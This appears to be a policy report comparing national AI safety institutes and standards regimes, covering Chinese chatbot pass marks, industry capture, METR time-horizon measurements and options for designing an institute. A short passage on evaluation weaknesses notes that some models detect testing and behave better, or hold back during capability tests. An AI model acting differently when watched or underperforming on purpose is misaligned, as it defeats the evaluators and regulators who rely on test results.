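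Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles. People must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. CAISI's tests had no comparable effect on the American decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June. But the letter was only one influence on Burnham. He had also spoken to the heads of AI companies, and Byrne's committee had published similar ideas two weeks earlier.

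AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to companies, and AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, advises the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These links help ministers hear bad news quickly. Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away.

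The British government now wants AISI to help write standards as well. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI would then both propose rules and supply the evidence for them, though other governments would decide whether to adopt them.

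### The British law that has not arrived

The UK's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI developers in its 2024 manifesto. By October 2026 the government had introduced no such bill, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some AI safety regulations, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

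ControlAI, a campaign group, says the government also promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. The group wants AISI to become a regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* agrees that AISI should be independent of ministers but argues that regulatory powers would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The two disagree largely about why companies cooperate with AISI. New powers might make companies less candid if they cooperate because AISI cannot punish them. But companies that cooperate to avoid regulation could become less cooperative once they no longer fear a law.

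In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British law, including no statutory right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, so that AISI could keep testing without also judging what the results should mean for a company. Parliament's human rights committee had called in September for a new oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

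On 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). He argued that most leading developers are in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Britain is certainly vulnerable to losing access, since it lost both Anthropic models in June when Washington restricted them, but it had no such law at the time. The EU can now demand information from the same developers, so their behaviour there will be a better test of Reynolds's prediction.

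### China's pass marks for chatbots

TC260, the National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee, drafts China's cybersecurity standards. Its members come from government bodies, research institutes and companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, helps direct its work.

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to assess their service's security and file with the CAC. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rules said little about how to carry out an assessment. TC260 provided more detail on 29 February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*.

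TC260-003 lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power or "core socialist values" to discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and unreliable medical answers. A company must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of the collected data by hand, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

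The company also writes at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks and tests the model on a random 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. For a separate test, it draws 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. Some questions in the second group concern China's political system, beliefs and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

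These are pass marks, which NIST's AI framework lacks, so officials can check them and companies know what they must achieve. But the company writes the questions and may do the assessment itself. A model could also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the score does not distinguish a political remark from dangerous medical advice. Because the document combines user protection with censorship, a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe as the British or American institute would define it.

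A provider submits its assessment report, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's local office, which can test the service before passing the file to the national regulator. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of registered services but not their scores. TC260 has no formal authority over these launches, but the numbers it sets help determine which ones go ahead.

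In April 2025 China issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. It keeps the basic approach of checking training data, answers and refusals. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary. The filing duty makes it binding in practice, much as NIST's guidance on random numbers bound vendors who needed to pass its validation programme. TC260 took less than five months to go from public draft to final technical document, and the national standard followed 14 months later. TC260 moved faster than the European committee partly because the regulator that needed the text also helped to direct TC260's work.

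China requires labels on AI-generated content through a compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025 (voluntary standards are coded "GB/T"), which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with government rules on such content. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and record the content's origin in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for this information and warn users. Visible labels are easy to crop out and metadata is easy to strip, so the system works best against careless users.

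China's amended Cybersecurity Law, the main legal change of 2026, took effect on 1 January. It commits the state to stronger AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives later AI rules a firmer basis in law, but it does not make TC260's recommended standards compulsory.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science minister run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods, researching standards and cooperating with other countries. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside a public research centre, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, so the Act gave an existing office a legal basis. The American institute's supporters in Congress want a similar legal basis for it.

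The Act gives the ministry the powers over companies. Developers of the largest models, defined by a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training and other conditions, must identify and reduce risks, prepare for safety incidents and report to the minister on what they have done. The minister can issue detailed instructions on how to meet these duties, and the institute's research can inform them. Technical work therefore has a clear route into binding rules, and an elected government is responsible for the final text.

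The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to stop or correct it, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Neither the ministry nor the institute approves models before release.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the public Information-technology Promotion Agency, publishes voluntary guides on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not make the guides binding. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, but it contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies.

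Japan had two main reasons for this approach. Officials worried that the country lagged behind others in AI investment and use, and that strict rules would widen the gap. A government panel also concluded in early 2025 that Japan should rely first on existing laws and voluntary measures, adding new obligations only where those failed. The approach works best when companies care what the government thinks of them. It gives the government little leverage over a foreign developer that does not, and the institute has no right to demand access to a model.

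### What the international network writes

Ten members, including the EU, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024; China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name drops "safety" and describes a narrower job that governments with different views of regulation can more easily agree on.

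The network has held three joint tests. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third covered AI agents, which can plan and use tools, and examined data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The published participant lists for these two tests name every member except the United States.

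American influence is much clearer in the network's first guidance, which members completed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) builds mainly on a NIST document, AI 800-2. In February, NIST had said the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its institute's efforts, and that the institute would keep advocating for US interests in the network. So a member can shape the common text without joining every test.

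The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. They should first define what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it and that the questions have not leaked into the model's training data. They should score every model the same way but may vary the instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may make another refuse or misunderstand, and the score would then understate what the second model can do. They should also compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers.

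This advice is useful but leaves out the hardest questions. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or studies of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so a government cannot determine from it when a model is too dangerous to release. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

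The network's guidance is voluntary. It is most likely to gain legal weight through the EU, whose Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guidance mentions this requirement, and a developer could cite the guidance as evidence of good method. Codex's food standards gained their force when a trade treaty referred to them, and no treaty yet refers to the network's work. The G20 agreement that Britain wants could change that.

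### The bodies compared

The table includes the American and European bodies for comparison.

| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models | Publication | Say over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026) | No statute | $10 million allocation in 2026, plus a loan | Voluntary agreements | Some reports, mainly on Chinese models since June 2026 | None |
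| UK: AISI | No statute | Over 100 technical experts; £120 million extra announced in 2026 | Voluntary | Free to publish, but companies write the system cards | None |
| EU: AI Office | AI Act | 36 staff in the model evaluation unit in August 2026 | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Must protect companies' confidential information | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China: TC260 | State standards system | Committee of officials, researchers and companies | None of its own; companies test and the CAC can check | Publishes standards; the CAC lists registered services without scores | None formally, but the CAC uses its requirements in filings |
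| South Korea: AI safety institute | AI Basic Act | Office within a public research centre | Cooperation; the ministry can investigate violations | Research and evaluation methods | None; the ministry can order corrections |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, no regulatory statute | Office within a public IT agency | Voluntary | Guides for companies | None |

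## How far does the historical record apply to AI institutes?

Most AI institutes are in much the same position as the National Bureau of Standards was when it tested the battery additive AD-X2. They measure a commercial product, and other people decide what to do about the result. But a laboratory can buy a battery additive in a shop, and only the developer can supply an unreleased AI model. AI models also change faster than any product in the earlier cases, and experts agree much less on how to test them.

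### Capture without votes

An AI institute is vulnerable to industry influence because it depends on developers for access to the models it tests. The British and American institutes see a model before release only if the company agrees, much as the committee behind OSHA's chemical limits saw exposure data only if manufacturers sent it. Companies can't pack a vote at an AI institute, as the steel companies did at the NFPA meeting, because the institute doesn't make decisions that way.

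METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had close access to Anthropic in 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and publish its main conclusions. One of these, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and that they can't fully check it. Builders who read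 BRE's report on Celotex insulation were worse off, because nobody told them that it left out the fire-resisting boards.

Companies also have other means of influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, listed 15 and asked policy experts in 17 interviews which the AI industry was using. Agenda-setting, such as promoting a company's own safety practices as the default for regulation, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and selective control of information in nine. Only one interviewee mentioned deliberate obstruction of standards committees, which some people suspected in the European dispute over ISO/IEC 42001.

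Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place in early 2024, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts therefore measure what informed outsiders worried about, not how often those things happened. The list also covers only influence by industry, so it leaves out the NSA's part in the random-number generator and the White House's reported part in removing the director of CAISI.

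The experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff between companies and government mattered. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were independent of the industry. Barring former employees of AI companies would reduce the industry's influence, but the institutes would also lose some of their best people. A safer approach would be to hire from the companies but keep those staff away from evaluations of their former employers.

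Competitors may also do less to expose each other's conduct than they did in the past. Hydrolevel and Carlon exposed their rivals' conduct because they had lost sales. The few companies that build the most advanced models compete hard, but they share an interest in light testing. A company whose model fails a test would still want to know why a rival's passed, but it could ask only if the institute published both results.

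### Tests that come before the standard

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that governments and companies give AI evaluations the authority of standards without the process that justifies it. They define a standard as technical, based on consensus and informed by experts in the relevant field. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it, but Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation comes first and takes the place of the agreement.

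ASTM's committee decided what a stable dresser had to withstand, and laboratories now check whether each dresser does. An AI developer can publish a score on a fairness benchmark although nobody has agreed what fairness requires in hiring or lending, and it can choose the benchmark on which its model does best. Abdu and Jacobs add that a developer that writes tests of its models for child safety or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on those subjects. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

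Abdu and Jacobs also analyse testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a Senate subcommittee that testing was far less developed for AI than for aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve it. They interpret his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving AI governance to technical experts. But Amodei was right about the state of testing, and public money for measurement would make governments less dependent on companies' experts.

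Abdu and Jacobs's contrast between evaluations and older standards also makes the standards look a little better than they were. OSHA adopted about 400 chemical limits without hearings, from a list that rested partly on companies' unpublished data. Abdu and Jacobs accept that private interests have taken over standards processes before, and they don't think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem by itself. They want experts in each kind of harm and the people affected to agree on what a system should achieve before they design the tests. The article analyses what companies and officials say, so it doesn't show how often officials mistake a test score for a standard. But it identifies a gap in the American system, where developers must now write their own minimum standards and hire auditors to check them.

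Outsiders cannot check the NSA's classified benchmark for hacking ability the way they checked NIST's random-number generator. NIST published the generator, so outside cryptographers could find the possible trapdoor and show that the output was not random. The NSA has a good reason for secrecy, but the public cannot judge the benchmark by its method or its results.

### How good is AI evaluation as measurement?

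METR's "time horizon" is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans, or are estimated to take them. In March 2026 METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model could do nearly all the tasks, so the test could hardly tell one very capable model from another. In January she had forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later she thought this was much too low.

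METR has since added longer tasks, and by November the best public models had reached 27 hours, though the exact figures are still uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, recalculates them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The trend held up well, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 20 hours might really be at 9 or 46. METR's figures would therefore be a poor legal threshold, though they are useful for following progress.

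Evaluators also measure some abilities much better than others. Software can check whether code works, but not whether a research plan is wise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Institutes therefore can't yet hand test writing over to the models.

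Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better than in ordinary use. None of the earlier cases had this problem. Pyjama fabric, for example, burns the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI evaluation can also miss a hazard that nobody thought to test for, as the flame test did.

These weaknesses make evidence that a model is safe less reliable than evidence that it is dangerous. If testers get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can. If they fail, they may have used poor instructions, the model may have held back, or someone may later find a way to get better results from it. It is therefore safer for a law to impose extra duties when a test finds a dangerous ability than to treat a pass as proof that a model is harmless.

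### A three-year standard and ten doublings

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can do, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times in three years. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a committee began three years of work, the best model at the end could do 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work. The first European standard for the AI Act took slightly longer than three years. At the same rate of progress, a test written at the start of such a process would be too easy to be useful by the end.

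The 1,024-hour figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the doubling time changes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the same committee would finish when models could do 35-hour tasks. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If it were 10% shorter than 3.6 months, the result would be about 2,200 hours, and if it were 10% longer, about 550. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue a standard, and the same arithmetic over that period gives a meaningless task length of about 30,000 working years.

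Each doubling of the time horizon also does not represent an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's original paper also found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks, so a long horizon in software does not imply the same ability in, say, running a hospital ward.

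Even the slower rate would make a fixed AI test obsolete within three years, whereas the dresser test stays valid because children of a given age weigh about the same from year to year. Other parts of an AI standard would last, such as a duty to record who approved a facial recognition match or to report a serious incident within a set time, because they don't depend on how capable the model is. Legislators could put such duties in standards that change slowly and let an institute replace the test questions whenever models become too capable for them.

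### Are private standards better than regulation?

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards would govern AI better than traditional regulation, though they do not claim that private standards are ideal. Their first reason is that competition lets users abandon a bad voluntary standard, as happened when users preferred Wi-Fi to Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks, whereas a bad government specification binds everyone until officials change it. They also argue that companies understand the technology better than regulators, that private committees can respond faster, and that standards cross borders more easily than laws.

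AI regulation has already been slow to keep up with the technology in some cases. European officials spent over a year designing the AI Act around systems with a single purpose, and had to revise it when ChatGPT appeared. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less computing power.

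The history of encryption partly supports the argument from competition, because companies in the 1990s were free to reject the NSA's designs and mostly did. But those companies would have suffered from weak encryption themselves. Parents could not tell that the flame retardant in their children's pyjamas might cause cancer, and the tenants of Grenfell Tower did not choose the cladding. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients will have had no say in which safety standard the developer adopted.

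The historical record gives less support to the claim about speed. Private bodies spent years on standards for dressers and the grid, and ASTM and the accounting boards made their quick decisions when politicians set the timetable.

Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too early. In the late 1980s many governments backed a set of computer network standards that ISO had planned in advance. Engineers found these standards too complex, and the internet's protocols were adopted instead because their designers had tested them in practice before approving them. An AI institute that turned an untested evaluation into a formal standard would risk repeating ISO's mistake.

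The proposal's largest weakness is that it depends on the threat of regulation. Mueller and Yoo expect companies to adopt demanding voluntary standards partly because governments might otherwise impose something worse. That threat is weak when the British government has just rejected compulsory testing and the American accord has no means of enforcement. Mueller and Yoo also mostly compare private standards with regulation by government alone. In the grid system, industry drafts the rules and a public regulator can reject them, which keeps much of the expertise they value. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants in a standards body, but like NERC's voting by segment, that could let companies block a standard they dislike.

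### Choosing a design for an AI institute

An institute that tests models should not also decide how much risk is acceptable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an analysis by Mingyan Liu, criticises President Trump's June order for having the NSA's director both set the standard for advanced models and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside has the means to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early.

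This would give the government a second expert opinion, which NIST lacked when it relied on the NSA. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government. BRE did not publish its 2002 cladding test because its client, a government department, did not publish it. The research centres would need a right to report disagreements to Congress. Separating testers from rule-makers also requires more than putting them in different buildings. In 1953 senators blamed the Bureau of Standards for the Post Office's fraud order because the order followed so directly from the Bureau's tests. Testers would face less pressure of this kind if rule-makers gave their own reasons for each decision.

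Approval by a public regulator is useful only if the regulator has enough staff to reject a proposed standard. FERC could demand better grid standards, but an AI regulator without its own specialists would probably approve whatever it received. A regulator of AI tests should also be able to rewrite them, as the Federal Trade Commission can with horse-racing rules, because waiting for a new draft would take too long.

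A compulsory fee would make an institute less dependent on annual budgets. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) notes that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017. The $100 million a year that one congressman proposed for the American institute would have been about 0.6% of that. The government should collect the money, so that no developer could threaten to withhold it. The fee would not stop political interference. Congress pressed FASB to change its rules in 2009 even though FASB had secure funding.

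Review dates would help with the problem that kept OSHA's 1971 limits in force, but the usual intervals are too long for AI tests. At the growth rate METR currently measures, task lengths would roughly triple in six months. It would be better to require a review as soon as the leading models come close to the limit of what a test can measure, as they did with METR's in early 2026, and to set a fixed date as a backstop. The old test should stay in force until a new one is ready, because automatic expiry would reward any company that delayed the replacement.

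The historical cases most strongly support a duty to publish. ASME's letter, the home builders' agreement and the British cladding test all did damage partly because important facts stayed hidden. An institute should publish its methods, results and margins of error, and withhold only details that would help someone cause harm. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a minimum rule for withheld information. It always allows the evaluator to disclose that a company removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. A legal duty to publish would also protect an institute from its own government. If a statute had required CAISI to publish, officials could not simply have told it to stop in June 2026.

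Licensed private regulators are the riskiest of these designs. Clark, then at OpenAI, and Hadfield proposed that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to check them. Each company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. This differs from self-regulation because the government sets the outcomes and can discipline the regulators. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that similar arrangements failed with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with the Boeing 737 MAX. They consider private certification of medical devices and Britain's approved regulators for lawyers more promising examples.

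The British cladding tests show how competition for clients can go wrong, because a laboratory that displeases a manufacturer may lose that manufacturer's business. The government could reduce that danger by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the compulsory fee. It should also repeat a sample of the audits. Congressional auditors compared the Joint Commission's hospital inspections with public ones and found that the Commission had missed serious problems. The White House accord provides none of these safeguards for its auditors. Even good auditors need an agreed standard to check against, and Abdu and Jacobs say AI evaluation lacks one.

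### Would companies stop cooperating?

The British government objects that developers might withhold their newest models if testing became compulsory. The objection deserves weight, because a company may tell an adviser things it would hide from an enforcer.

But voluntary access is already limited. Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and the EU's AI Office has had to ask companies for more than they volunteered.

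The risk that developers will withdraw also depends on the country. A developer based in California cannot escape an American law by leaving Britain, and leaving the whole EU would be expensive. Britain is more exposed because its market is smaller, so it would be wise to ask for much the same information as the EU does. A company would then save little by avoiding Britain alone.

Experience suggests that companies and governments participate more in standards work once it has legal force. Power companies went on drafting and voting on grid standards after these became binding in 2007, because others would otherwise have written the rules for them. More governments came to Codex meetings after trade law gave its standards weight, but they also became more guarded. An AI law should therefore protect candour directly. A regulator, not the institute, would hold the power to demand access and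 impose penalties. Information a company volunteered beyond its legal duties could not be used to punish it, unless it had concealed a danger. Congress gave companies a similar protection for what they told NIST during its work on the Cybersecurity Framework.
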